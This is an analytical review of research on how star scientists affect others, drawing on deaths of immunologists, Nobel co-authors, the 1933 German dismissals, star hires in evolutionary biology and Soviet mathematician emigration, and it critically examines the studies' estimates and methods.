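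Oettl found that the death of a maven hurt co-authors' work and the death of a lone wolf did not. If the stars' status explained his results, the opposite should have happened, since lone wolves had plenty of status. Excluding everyone who had served on the editorial board of *The Journal of Immunology* hardly changed the estimates. When he left out co-authors' papers in that journal, where a gatekeeper would have had the most influence, the losses shrank to 13% for all-stars and 12% for mavens, and the maven estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Mavens might still have had influence that does not appear in a publication record, such as a seat on a grant panel.

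A more serious problem is that the finding about lone wolves depends on only 17 deaths. Oettl's standard errors account for repeated observations of the same pair of scientist and co-author, but not for events that affect all of one scientist's co-authors together. If a lone wolf's specialty flourished after the death, about 80 co-authors would have done well at once. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the reported errors.

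Mavens are more numerous, but on average they had been thanked just over three times in their careers, so one generous author could determine whether a scientist was classed as a maven or a nonstar. Removing the four scientists of each type who were closest to the cut-offs left the results largely unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring. Oettl also could not separate sudden deaths from expected ones. However, the scientists' own output did not decline before they died, and advance warning would if anything make the estimated losses too small.

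It is also unclear how far results from immunology apply to other fields. *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact* (Danús, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) found that political scientists who are cut off from the network of acknowledgements have less influential publications. According to Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties ‘more important’ than co-authorship* (2026), the study covered more than 130,000 articles, and informal ties predicted success better than co-authorship did, even after matching scholars on factors such as seniority and institutional prestige. But success may attract informal ties as well as result from them. The study also does not show what happens to co-authors when a helpful person disappears.

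*How plugging into well-connected colleagues can help research fly*, an article in The Conversation, offers a closer parallel to the mavens. In it, researchers summarise their own study of feedback on papers. Comments from academics with well-connected contacts helped a paper's publication success much more than comments from isolated academics, and the more helpful commenters were not necessarily the best known or most senior. So there is some support for Oettl's general idea from outside immunology, but no repetition of his test.

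### How a star's status rubs off on co-authors

A star can also change a co-author's career without helping them. Scientists cannot read everything, so they may take a famous researcher's choice of collaborator as a sign that the collaborator's work is worth reading. Betancourt, Jochem and Otner (2023), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, call a collaboration a "pipe" when it carries knowledge to the co-author and a "prism" when it changes how other people see the co-author.

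To isolate the effect of reputation, one study looked for papers that the star could not have improved. It tracked citations to papers that physicists who had written with a future Nobel laureate had published before the prize and without the laureate. In a stricter sample, the papers also predated the pair's first collaboration. The content of a published paper is fixed, so a rise in citations after the prize must come from its readers.

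The control group consists of co-authors of physicists who were nominated for the Nobel Prize between 1901 and 1950 but never won. Nominations stay secret for 50 years, so a nomination should have had little effect on anyone's public reputation. Winners and nominees had similar records beforehand, averaging 17.3 and 17.0 papers. The study compares 425 co-authors of winners with 1,752 co-authors of nominees, measuring the change in citations after a prize against the change after a first nomination.

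Betancourt and colleagues calculate that citations to the co-authors' earlier papers rose by 59% relative to the control group, and by 29% in the stricter sample. These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. The underlying coefficients are 0.016 and 0.013, so one plus a paper's running total of citations grew by 1.6% and 1.3%. To get 59%, they multiplied 1.6% by the 15.4 papers that an average co-author had written, which gives about 0.25 extra citations, and divided this by the 0.42 citations that the co-author had been receiving per year. The 0.25 comes from a model of cumulative citations and the 0.42 is annual, so the result isn't a proper growth rate. It is safer to conclude that citations rose a little from a very low base.

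The timing is consistent with an effect of the prize. Betancourt and colleagues repeated the stricter analysis in five-year windows centred on different years. The effect was significant in only one of the 17 windows, the one centred on the award.

The gain was also larger for people who had written more than one paper with the laureate (a coefficient of 0.027, against 0.010 for those with only one). Other physicists were more likely to know about their connection to the laureate. Co-authors who were already highly cited gained nothing, presumably because readers already trusted them without a laureate's endorsement, though only 15 of the winners' co-authors were in this group.

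Much of this may instead be explained by the attention a Nobel Prize draws to a subject as well as a person, since frequent collaborators probably work on the subjects closest to the laureate's. The regressions allow for changes in the popularity of 65 research areas, but an area like nuclear physics is much broader than a single prize-winning discovery. The size of the effect today is also uncertain. Readers now see a paper's citation count when they search for it, which may make the authors' connections less important, but they also have far more papers to choose from.

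Reputation probably explains little of the loss to co-authors after a scientist's death. The joint papers remain on their records, so the endorsement those papers provide should last, and a maven had less status to share. Reputation matters more when judging people who have worked with a star, because their citations can rise even if their work has not improved.

The extra attention a star brings to collaborators may benefit science as a whole when it rescues neglected work, though science gains little if readers merely cite one physicist instead of another. Bibliometricians call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then becomes highly cited. One example is the 1935 article on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which did not receive widespread attention until 1994. After a Nobel Prize, the rediscovery rate of sleeping beauties by the laureate's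 co-authors rose by 19% relative to the control group, and by 29% among papers that predated the first collaboration.

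## Colleagues, co-authors and doctoral students after the German dismissals of 1933

Most of the co-authors in the studies of deaths worked at a different institution from the star, so those studies provide little evidence about colleagues in the star's department, many of whom never wrote a paper with the star. The German dismissals of 1933 provide better evidence, because they removed many scientists from some departments and none from others. The economist Fabian Waldinger used them to study colleagues, co-authors and doctoral students. Professors who kept their posts published about as much as before, even if they had lost excellent colleagues. Those who had lost a highly cited co-author seem to have published less, and doctoral students did much worse.

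### The law of April 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazi party took power, the government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. It forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" to retire, including anyone with a Jewish grandparent. It also covered people whose political past made them suspect, including every member of the Communist Party. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university lecturers who were not.

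At first the law exempted people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Some of them, such as the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, resigned anyway. The government abolished the exemption in 1935.

According to an early count, 1,111 of 7,266 university researchers, or about 15%, were dismissed in 1933 and 1934. For physics, chemistry and mathematics, Waldinger compiled his own list, mainly from a directory that an aid organisation had published in 1936 to help dismissed scholars find work abroad.

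| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start of 1933 | 287 | 466 | 224 |
| Dismissed in 1933 and 1934 | 39 (13.6%) | 61 (13.1%) | 41 (18.3%) |
| Their share of all papers, 1925–1932 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Their share of papers weighted by citations | 39.4% | 19.0% | 46.8% |
| Departments that lost nobody (of 33) | 17 | 14 | 15 |

The dismissed physicists and mathematicians, who included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, were cited far more often than those who stayed. The difference was much smaller in chemistry.

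Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated immediately. The few who remained in Germany could no longer use university laboratories, and most of them died in concentration camps or killed themselves. For colleagues who kept their posts, a dismissal therefore ended collaboration almost as completely as a death would have.

### Why the uneven losses allow a comparison

The University of Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 9 of its 21 physicists, but none of its 17 chemists. The University of Munich lost 3 of its 12 physicists and none of its mathematicians. The 1933 law selected people by ancestry and politics, not by their research, and many scientists would not have known that a colleague had a Jewish grandparent.

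Waldinger could therefore apply difference-in-differences, with the departments that lost few or none of their people as the comparison group.

The affected departments were larger and better to begin with, which would be a problem only if their output had already been on a different path. To check, Waldinger used only pre-1933 data and pretended that the dismissals had happened in 1930. He found no difference in trends.

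The dismissals left departments with fewer scientists, but the average quality of those who remained could fall or rise. Göttingen's physicists lost some of their best colleagues, and the department's average citation record fell by more than half. In Munich the average rose because the three dismissed physicists were cited less than the rest. Waldinger could therefore test separately whether the quality of colleagues matters and whether their number does.

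### What happened to the colleagues who stayed

Waldinger used published lecture lists to find out who taught at each of Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938. He then counted each scientist's articles in leading journals, as well as the citations that those articles received over the next fifty years. The main sample contains 258 physicists, 413 chemists and 183 mathematicians who stayed. The regression is

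Publicationsᵢₜ = β₁ + β₂ · PeerQualityₜ₋₁ + β₃ · NumberOfPeersₜ₋₁ + controls

where i is a scientist and t a year. PeerQuality is the average number of citation-weighted publications that the scientist's colleagues produced per year over the whole period. It changes only when someone joins or leaves, so Einstein counts the same in a good year as in a bad one. The controls allow for age, the calendar year, the department and each scientist's usual level of output. Colleagues enter with a delay of one year because papers take time to appear, though physics moved fast: Werner Heisenberg discussed quantum mechanics with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen in 1926 and published his uncertainty principle in 1927.

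Good scientists prefer good departments, so this regression alone would have given a distorted result. Waldinger therefore used the dismissals as an instrumental variable, an outside cause that changes a scientist's colleagues without affecting the scientist's output in any other way. He first estimated how much the dismissals changed the quality and number of colleagues in each department, then checked whether the output of the scientists who stayed had moved with those changes.

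In physics, dismissals that should have lowered a department's average quality by one point actually lowered it by 0.61 points. The physicists who stayed in such a department published 0.03 more papers a year. Dividing 0.03 by −0.61 gives an effect of about −0.05 papers a year for each extra point of quality. The full calculation, which also accounts for the number of colleagues, gives −0.059.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
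|---|---|---|---|
| Average papers per year | 0.47 | 1.69 | 0.33 |
| Effect of one more point of colleagues' quality (standard error) | −0.059 (0.044) | −0.011 (0.014) | −0.017 (0.026) |
| Effect of one more colleague (standard error) | 0.053 (0.051) | 0.018 (0.010) | 0.031 (0.027) |

None of these estimates is significant, and all three for quality have the opposite sign from what we would expect if good colleagues helped. The figures come from Waldinger's 2009 draft, but those in the published article are very similar, according to 小野塚 (2012), *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a review in a Japanese labour studies journal. Waldinger concludes in the published article that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers.

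### How large an effect the data rule out

An insignificant estimate can mean that there is no effect, or that the data are too noisy to detect one. To distinguish the two, Waldinger calculates how much output could fall if an average department lost one Nobel laureate. With 95% confidence, he rules out a fall of more than 0.0017 papers a year for each remaining physicist, or 0.05 for each remaining chemist. For mathematicians, who have no Nobel Prize, he uses the loss of one of the top 20 researchers and rules out a fall of more than 0.054 papers.

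Relative to average output, these limits are 0.4% in physics, 3% in chemistry and 16% in mathematics. The limit for mathematics is not very informative because it allows a loss twice as large as the 8% that co-authors suffered when a star life scientist died. The limit for physics is probably too tight because it comes from the direct comparison of departments, in which physicists who had lost good colleagues happened to publish slightly more. For the same loss of quality, the instrumental-variable estimate rules out only a fall of more than about 0.03 papers, or 6% of average output.

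Losing a laureate also leaves a department with one person fewer, which the thought experiment does not account for. All three estimates for the number of colleagues are positive. In physics, the plausible effect of one more colleague ranges from a loss of 0.05 papers to a gain of 0.15, which is almost a third of average output. So there is good evidence that the quality of local colleagues mattered little in physics and chemistry, but much weaker evidence that their number did not matter.

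The draft's appendix contains one contrary result. In a regression designed for counts, similar to those in the studies of deaths, mathematicians who stayed published about 16% fewer papers for each colleague they lost, significant at the 5% level. This may well be chance, because the appendix table contains 24 estimates and about one should be significant at that level by luck. Two were, and both are versions of this result.

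A department may be too broad a group, since an experimental physicist may learn little from an astronomer. Waldinger therefore repeated the analysis counting only colleagues with the same specialisation, 3.5 people on average. He again found no effect in physics or chemistry. In mathematics, where most people worked in several areas, the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion. He also found no effect when he looked separately at scientists under and over 50, or at the influence of the most cited third of colleagues, although some of these estimates are also imprecise.

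Waldinger had to leave the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, one of the most important physics journals of the time, out of his data because the citation database does not cover it after 1927. The journal printed about 700 papers in 1930 alone. If physicists who had lost good colleagues published less there, the study would not show it. The chemistry results are the most convincing because chemistry has the largest sample and no gap of this kind.

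### Could something have hidden a loss?

German universities were in turmoil after 1933, and the people who stayed often had to take over their dismissed colleagues' teaching. Both would have reduced output in the affected departments and made the dismissed colleagues look more important than they were. Waldinger found no drop in output, so this disruption cannot explain his result. His result also held when he left out 1933 and 1934.

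A more serious possibility is that something else raised output in the same departments. For example, the dismissals left professorships vacant, and ambitious scientists may have worked harder to get one. However, scientists in affected departments were no more likely to be promoted than those in unaffected departments.

The government might also have compensated affected departments with money. Salaries hardly changed, but scientists could apply for grants from the Notgemeinschaft, the main German funder of research projects. Waldinger found lists of grant holders for 1928/29 and 1937/38. Physicists in departments that had lost their best people became less likely to hold a grant, and there was no clear change in chemistry or mathematics. The lists do not give amounts, so the same people may have received larger grants.

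Scientists who stayed could have taken over the laboratories and experiments of those who left, which could have offset the loss of their colleagues. Waldinger also found no effect of colleagues' quality on mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who do not need laboratories. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because the results for these groups are the least precise. There were only 50 theoretical physicists, and the standard error for them is more than twice as large as for physicists in general.

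### Why local colleagues may have mattered so little

Departments were small. The 287 physicists were spread over 33 universities, or about nine per department, and someone with a narrow research problem may have had nobody nearby to discuss it with. Colleagues in the same department also rarely wrote papers together. Only 4% of papers in physics, 5% in chemistry and 3% in mathematics had a co-author from the same university's faculty.

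Waldinger's explanation is that established scientists had good contacts elsewhere. They wrote to each other often, met at conferences and moved between universities. When Bohr lectured in Göttingen for two weeks in the summer of 1922, quantum physicists came from all over Germany and from abroad. Professors with such contacts might not have depended much on colleagues in their own department.

Waldinger also measured the quality of colleagues by their citations. In Oettl's study of immunologists, citations were a poor guide to who helped others, and the death of a productive but unhelpful scientist did not reduce co-authors' output. A German department may therefore have lost some very helpful people whose departure barely changed its citation average. 小野塚 notes that Waldinger's study has no information on how colleagues interacted, and suggests that the results might differ in universities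 that give researchers more opportunities to meet.

The data also end in 1938, five years after the first dismissals. If good colleagues help people choose better research problems, the harm from losing them could take longer than that to appear. According to 小野塚, the published article mentions this as a possible reason for finding no effect.

### Co-authors

The 2009 draft also examines scientists who lost a co-author. It covers only co-authors with faculty posts, most of whom worked at other universities. It leaves out mathematics because only one mathematician who stayed had lost a co-author. Waldinger reports that losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

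These percentages are less reliable than they look. The regression has separate terms for the number of co-authors lost and their average quality, and the percentages appear to come from the quality term alone, whose coefficients are −0.128 and −0.165. In physics, the coefficient for the number of co-authors lost is +8.4, with a standard error of 8.6. Both figures are larger than the 5.1 citation-weighted publications that an average physicist produced in a year. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to establish whether losing an average co-author reduced a physicist's output. The regression does show that scientists who lost highly cited co-authors did worse than those who lost less cited ones.

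This pattern remained when Waldinger left out everything written with the dismissed co-author, so it did not come only from the end of joint papers. In chemistry, the quality coefficient became more negative, going from −0.163 to −0.286. This is strange because leaving out joint papers lowers a scientist's output before 1933, which should make the fall afterwards look smaller.

Losing a good co-author seemed to hurt only scientists who had published with that person within about four years before 1933. The evidence that older collaborations did not matter comes almost entirely from chemistry, because the estimate for physics is too imprecise to rule out even a large loss. After the deaths of star life scientists, by contrast, it made little difference how recent the last joint paper was.

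In Waldinger's graphs, physicists who had lost a highly productive co-author published less at first but recovered after some years, whereas the life scientists whose co-authors had died did not recover. The output of chemists who lost a co-author may already have been declining slightly before 1933, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of the loss.

The published article seems to have dropped the co-author estimates. Its abstract reports only the result for local colleagues. 小野塚's review describes the analyses of departments, specialisations and top colleagues without mentioning co-authors, and uses the study by Azoulay and colleagues for evidence on them. The 13% and 16.5% are therefore best treated as working-paper results. They are consistent with the finding from studies of deaths that losing a good collaborator is harmful, but they add little to what is known about the size of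 the loss.

### Doctoral students

At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, how mathematics in Göttingen was doing now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more." The loss was a serious problem for students who had come to Göttingen to write a dissertation.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Their careers ended long ago, so he could see what became of them decades later. As with professors, he used the dismissals to isolate changes in the quality of each department's faculty, and compared students who graduated from the same department before and after the dismissals.

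| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are very large, since a difference of one standard deviation between departments changed each outcome by slightly more than half of its average. The result does not depend on a few famous students, because the effect also appears in whether students were cited at all.

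In an abstract of another version of the peer-effects paper, Waldinger explains the contrast with professors by arguing that the local department matters much more to young researchers because they do not yet belong to a professional network outside it. A professor who loses a good colleague can write to someone in another city, but a student may know hardly anyone else who could suggest a problem or notice that a proof is wrong.

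However, the comparison between students and professors is imperfect because the student results cover only mathematics, where the results for professors are least precise. Mathematics professors could have lost up to 16% of their output when a top colleague left without the study detecting it. The data are therefore compatible with a big effect on students and a moderate one on professors.

Disruption could not explain the professors' results, but it is a more serious objection to the results for students, because it would exaggerate the effect on them. Some students lost their supervisor halfway through a dissertation, and supervisors who had emigrated could hardly continue to advise them. Part of the damage may therefore come from the interruption, and would not occur in a department that had always been weaker.

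Student intake may also have changed. Before 1933, outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to write their dissertations. If they went elsewhere once the famous professors had gone, the graduates of those departments would have done worse even with equally good teaching. Waldinger found the same result when he left out Jewish students, so a change in their number, at least, does not explain it.

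Another limitation is that the dismissals lowered average faculty quality in only seven of the 33 mathematics departments, so the estimates depend heavily on what happened to students in those seven, above all Göttingen and Berlin.

Even half the estimated effect would be far larger than any effect found for established colleagues. For people deciding whether to join a strong research group early in their careers, the student results are probably more relevant than those for professors. However, the results do not separate the effect of better teaching and advice from that of better connections. A well-known professor can help a former student get a job, which would raise the chance of a professorship without improving the student's research. Lifetime citations also rose, and they depend less directly on such help.

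### Why departments declined even though professors published as before

The dismissals could have done serious harm to German science even if the colleagues who stayed were no less productive. Before 1933, the 287 physicists produced about 1,460 citation-weighted publications a year, and the 39 who had to leave produced about 580 of them. If everyone else had continued exactly as before, the total would still have fallen by 39%, and the average per physicist would have fallen from 5.1 to about 3.5.

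Universities could not quickly make up for such losses. Many dismissed professors were officially in early retirement, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary. In November 1934, the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 professorships were vacant, when two or three would have been normal.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared these losses of scientists with the destruction of university buildings by Allied bombs. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical capital temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations.

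The fourfold difference between the effects of losing staff and losing buildings does not measure spillovers, because a department that loses a scientist also loses that scientist's own papers, while the occupants of a bombed building could often keep working elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't show where a university should spend its money, because 10% of the staff and 10% of the buildings may have very different costs.

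Waldinger finds that dismissing stars reduced output much more than dismissing other scientists, which he attributes to stars' role in attracting other successful scientists. This is consistent with the finding that local colleagues published as before, because a star may do little for the output of people already in the department but still determine who applies for the next vacancy. A study that follows only the people who stayed cannot detect this effect on recruitment.

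### How far the results apply today

In the 1920s and 1930s, German scientists already published in refereed journals, attended conferences and collaborated across universities. Waldinger argues that local colleagues probably matter even less now, because travel and communication are much cheaper. His results also cast doubt on the idea that cheap communication made location unimportant, since he found no local effect even when scientists had to rely on letters.

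This argument works better for mathematics than for laboratory science. Modern experiments often need large teams and expensive machines, and people who share a machine may depend on each other in ways that a chemist in 1930 did not. Losing buildings and equipment may also do more lasting damage now. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and persistent fall in output, whereas German departments eventually recovered from wartime bombing.

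## How a star's arrival or exit changes departments and fields

Waldinger's German results suggest that stars matter to a department mainly because they attract other good scientists. If so, hiring a star should do more for the quality of later recruits than for the output of people already there. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) found this pattern in North American evolutionary biology. But a star also takes up posts, journal space and attention that others could have had. Studies of Soviet mathematicians and of American life scientists show that this competition can cancel the benefits.

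### Star hires in evolutionary biology

Agrawal and colleagues followed 140 universities in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They collected the roughly 150,000 articles cited by 15,256 articles in the field's four society journals. A "department" in the study is everyone at a university who wrote at least three of the cited articles, including any who worked in chemistry or statistics. They weighted each paper by the number of citations it received from the society journals within five years.

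A scientist counts as a star in any year in which the weighted total of their earlier papers is in the top tenth. Stars produced 15.3 citation-weighted publications a year and other scientists 2.4. From 1985 onwards, 106 of the 140 departments hired a first star. The regression compares each department before and after that hire, using departments without a star as controls:

E[Yᵢₜ] = exp(α · Starᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β · ln(Scientistsᵢₜ) + δₜ + μᵢ)

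Yᵢₜ is the output of department i in year t, and Star changes from 0 to 1 when the star arrives. The other terms control for the department's size, the calendar year and any characteristics of the department that don't change over time.

Excluding the star's own output, a department's output rises by 46% after the star arrives (α = 0.377). Departments had produced about 48 citation-weighted publications a year before the arrival, so the gain is about 22 a year, more than an average star produces alone. However, papers that colleagues wrote with the star still count towards the colleagues' output, so the star helped to write some of those 22.

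### Existing colleagues and later recruits

Agrawal and colleagues call a scientist "related" to the star if the scientist had already cited the star's work, which only 9% of existing colleagues had done.

| Change after a star's arrival | Everyone | Related to the star | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department output, without the star | +46% | +317% | +24% (significant only at 10%) |
| Output per existing colleague | −6% (not significant) | +96% | −16% (not significant) |
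| Earlier record of new recruits | +64% | +417% | +53% |

The percentage gains for related scientists are so large because their initial output was close to zero. In absolute terms, related scientists added about 9 citation-weighted publications a year to the department's output, and unrelated scientists added about 11.

Existing colleagues who worked on related topics doubled their output, but this explains little of the department's rise. Averaged over all existing colleagues, the gain was 0.12 citation-weighted publications per person a year. An average department had about 11 existing colleagues, so they contributed roughly 1.3 of the extra 22. Most of the rest must have come from people who arrived after the star.

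The estimate for existing colleagues as a whole is compatible with anything from a 24% loss to a 17% gain. It is consistent with the German result that local colleagues made no clear difference, but it is too imprecise to add much support.

Joint work with the star accounts for most of what related colleagues gained. When the regression includes the number of papers written with the star, the colleagues' remaining gain is not distinguishable from zero. This result is partly arithmetic, because the joint papers count towards the colleagues' output.

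In *The University as a Local Idea Space*, Kuld (2021) found a similar divide among 967 highly cited economists, using 7,291 of their articles. Articles in high-profile journals received around 30% more citations if they referred to work by someone then at the author's university. Kuld compared articles by the same team in the same type of journal, so the gap is not only due to some economists being better than others. References to people who joined the university only after publication made no significant difference, and neither did the number of star colleagues working on other topics. Colleagues therefore seem to help when they work on the same problems, as in the studies of co-authors whose star had died.

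Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a star's arrival may hurt scientists working on unrelated topics because a department has a fixed number of vacancies. For example, a department with ten vacancies might normally divide them equally between two topics. If a star in the first topic improves the applicants in both, but more in the first, the department might instead hire seven people in the first and three in the second. Scientists in the second topic then get better new colleagues but fewer of them. They are worse off if losing two hires hurts them more than the higher quality of the other three helps.

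The effects also depended on the department's rank. Outside the top 25, output rose by about 76% and the average record of new recruits more than tripled. In the top 25, the department's output did not change and existing colleagues' output fell by 46%, a drop the article does not discuss. The ranking method may explain part of this drop. It uses output in the year before the star arrived, so some departments probably made the top 25 because of an unusually good year and then returned to their normal output. The same problem would exaggerate the gains of lower-ranked departments.

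### Did the star cause the rise?

A star hire, unlike a sudden death, is a choice by both the star and the university. Stars may prefer departments that are already improving, and a university with new money may hire a star and several other good people at once.

Agrawal and colleagues tried several ways of ruling this out:

- **Earlier trends.** Output in the ten years before the hire was roughly flat, so stars do not seem to have joined departments that were already rising.
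- **A neighbouring field.** If the whole university had become richer, its developmental biologists should have improved too. Their output and recruits did not change significantly when a star evolutionary biologist arrived.
- **Grants.** Allowing for money from the National Science Foundation's main programme for the field left the estimates almost unchanged.
- **Departures.** After a star left, the department's output fell by 17%, existing colleagues' output by 21% and the average record of new recruits by 45%.

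None of these tests would detect a university's decision to build up evolutionary biology in particular. Output would be flat until the decision, developmental biology would gain nothing, and the university's own money would not appear in the grant data. Departures raise a similar problem, since stars may leave when they see a department declining.

The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed each department to follow its own trend, the estimated rise in output shrank from 46% to 22%, while the estimated improvement in recruits grew. *Why Stars Matter* (2014), an earlier draft, used the number of stars elsewhere who were likely to move to a given university as an instrumental variable and reported that the main results held. The published article does not include this test. It describes its findings as only "suggestive", which seems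 fair.

Even if the star did cause the improvement, other departments probably lost much of what the star's department gained. The typical recruit had already been publishing elsewhere for almost ten years. When such a person moves to be near a star, their old department loses a good scientist. Agrawal and colleagues therefore think their results fit a redistribution of talent better than an increase in total output.

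### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The collapse of the Soviet Union is a better test of how newcomers affect a whole field, because mathematicians had not expected it when they chose their specialities. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), identified 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The émigrés were much more productive than average. Between 1992 and 2008, those in the United States each published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician.

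Decades of isolation had led the Soviet Union and the United States to specialise in different areas of mathematics. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 in statistics. American specialists in integral equations therefore faced many new rivals and ideas, while American statisticians faced few.

Soviet mathematicians brought valuable ideas to the United States. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked the Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin for help and discovered a body of Soviet work on similar questions. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. But the immigrants also took academic jobs. Reshetikhin took a post at Harvard, and in 1991–92, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made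 up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in the American Mathematical Society's survey. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12%, and the society named highly qualified immigrants as a leading cause.

Borjas and Doran found that competition from Soviet émigrés outweighed the benefit of their new ideas. American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They were less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of Americans whose research resembled the Soviets' lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

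These American specialities might have declined anyway. Statistics and computer science, which had few Soviets, may have grown in the 1990s for unrelated reasons, which would make the other fields look worse by comparison. However, the effects also varied between countries, depending on how many émigrés each received and how closely its mathematicians were tied to the international journals. A general shift between fields would not obviously produce that pattern.

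In total, the émigrés' papers roughly made up for what the Americans lost, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the amount of mathematics. They use a simple model to explain how this can happen even when ideas do spread. Suppose the number of mathematicians grows by a proportion m. Let φ be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s the share of output due to resources such as posts and computers. In the simplest version of the model, the change in what one more mathematician adds is

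- (φ − s) · m while resources are fixed
- φ · m once resources have grown in proportion.

If φ is 0.2 and s is 0.3 (both invented values), a 10% increase in the number of mathematicians lowers each one's contribution by 1% at first but raises it by 2% in the long run. The same arrival can therefore be harmful in a field with a fixed number of posts and helpful in one that is expanding.

### Competitors, colleagues and co-authors left behind

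Emigration also changed the working lives of the 11,173 Soviet mathematicians who stayed. In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran measured how many peers each of them had lost among people working on the same topics, people at the same institution, and co-authors. For topics, they weighted the loss in each field by the share of the mathematician's earlier papers in that field. A mathematician with half their papers in a field that lost 20% of its output to emigration, and half in a field that lost 10%, would have a loss of 15%.

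Neither the mathematicians who left nor their peers were a random selection, so Borjas and Doran used the share of peers with Jewish surnames as an instrumental variable. Jewish mathematicians had faced discrimination and could get Israeli citizenship automatically, and 17.4% of mathematicians with Jewish surnames emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. Nobody could have known before 1990 that having many Jewish colleagues would later mean losing many of them.

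| Peers lost | Change in papers per year for every 10 percentage points lost (standard error) | Relative to the earlier average of 0.8 papers |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | +0.056 (0.029) | +7% |
| People at the same institution | +0.043 (0.037) | +5% |
| Co-authors | −0.006 (0.017) | −1% |

Soviet mathematicians published more after their competitors emigrated. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level when the regression includes all three kinds of loss, but it is larger and clearly significant when the regression includes only the loss of competitors. One explanation is that Soviet journals had pages to fill after their best contributors left. That cannot be the full explanation, because the mathematicians who stayed also published more in about forty leading international journals. They may have benefited from the posts, research money and students that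 the émigrés left behind.

Losing colleagues at the same institution had no clear effect, as in Germany after 1933, and losing an average co-author made little difference. But the 5% of mathematicians with the best co-authors published 8% less for every 10% of their co-authors who emigrated. Mathematicians who had worked with someone very good therefore had a loss similar to the one that followed the deaths of star life scientists. Émigrés could still answer letters and write joint papers, so the loss was probably smaller than if they had died.

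These results help to explain why studies of stars seem to disagree. A star helps some people and competes with many others, so a study's findings depend on which group it examines. Studies of co-authors measure mostly the help, while a study of everyone in a field also measures the effects of competition.

### What happens to a subfield when its star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the two groups directly. It studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41% of the deaths were sudden.

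"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" defines a star's subfields using every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author. For each one, an algorithm from the medical database PubMed found articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. A yeast paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, led to 72 related articles, which make up one subfield. The algorithm ignores citations and collaborations, so it does not favour the star's friends.

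Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 similar ones whose star was alive. They counted the articles published in each subfield every year, leaving out the star's own.

| Articles in the star's subfields | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By the star's collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| All | +5.2% (significant only at 10%) |

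The article estimates that collaborators' output fell by 20.7%, although PBS reported a fall of about 40%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, so their decline reduced a subfield's output by roughly 2%, while the increase among everyone else added between 7% and 8%. The 2% figure may be too low, because the study could identify only collaborators who were on the faculty of an American medical school or had an NIH grant, and so often counted former students and foreign partners as outsiders.

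The additional articles were unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' articles in the most-cited 1% of biomedical papers rose by 38%, and the number between the top 5% and the top 1% rose by 26%. The number in the less-cited half did not increase.

Most of the authors behind this growth had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were usually not beginners. They worked on its central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. Articles that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by 14%, while those that did cite such work did not increase. The newcomers seem to have added new approaches alongside the old ones, and they rarely overturned the star's findings.

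### Why newcomers had stayed away

The data do not support the suspicion that stars block rivals by controlling grants and journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had served on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal.

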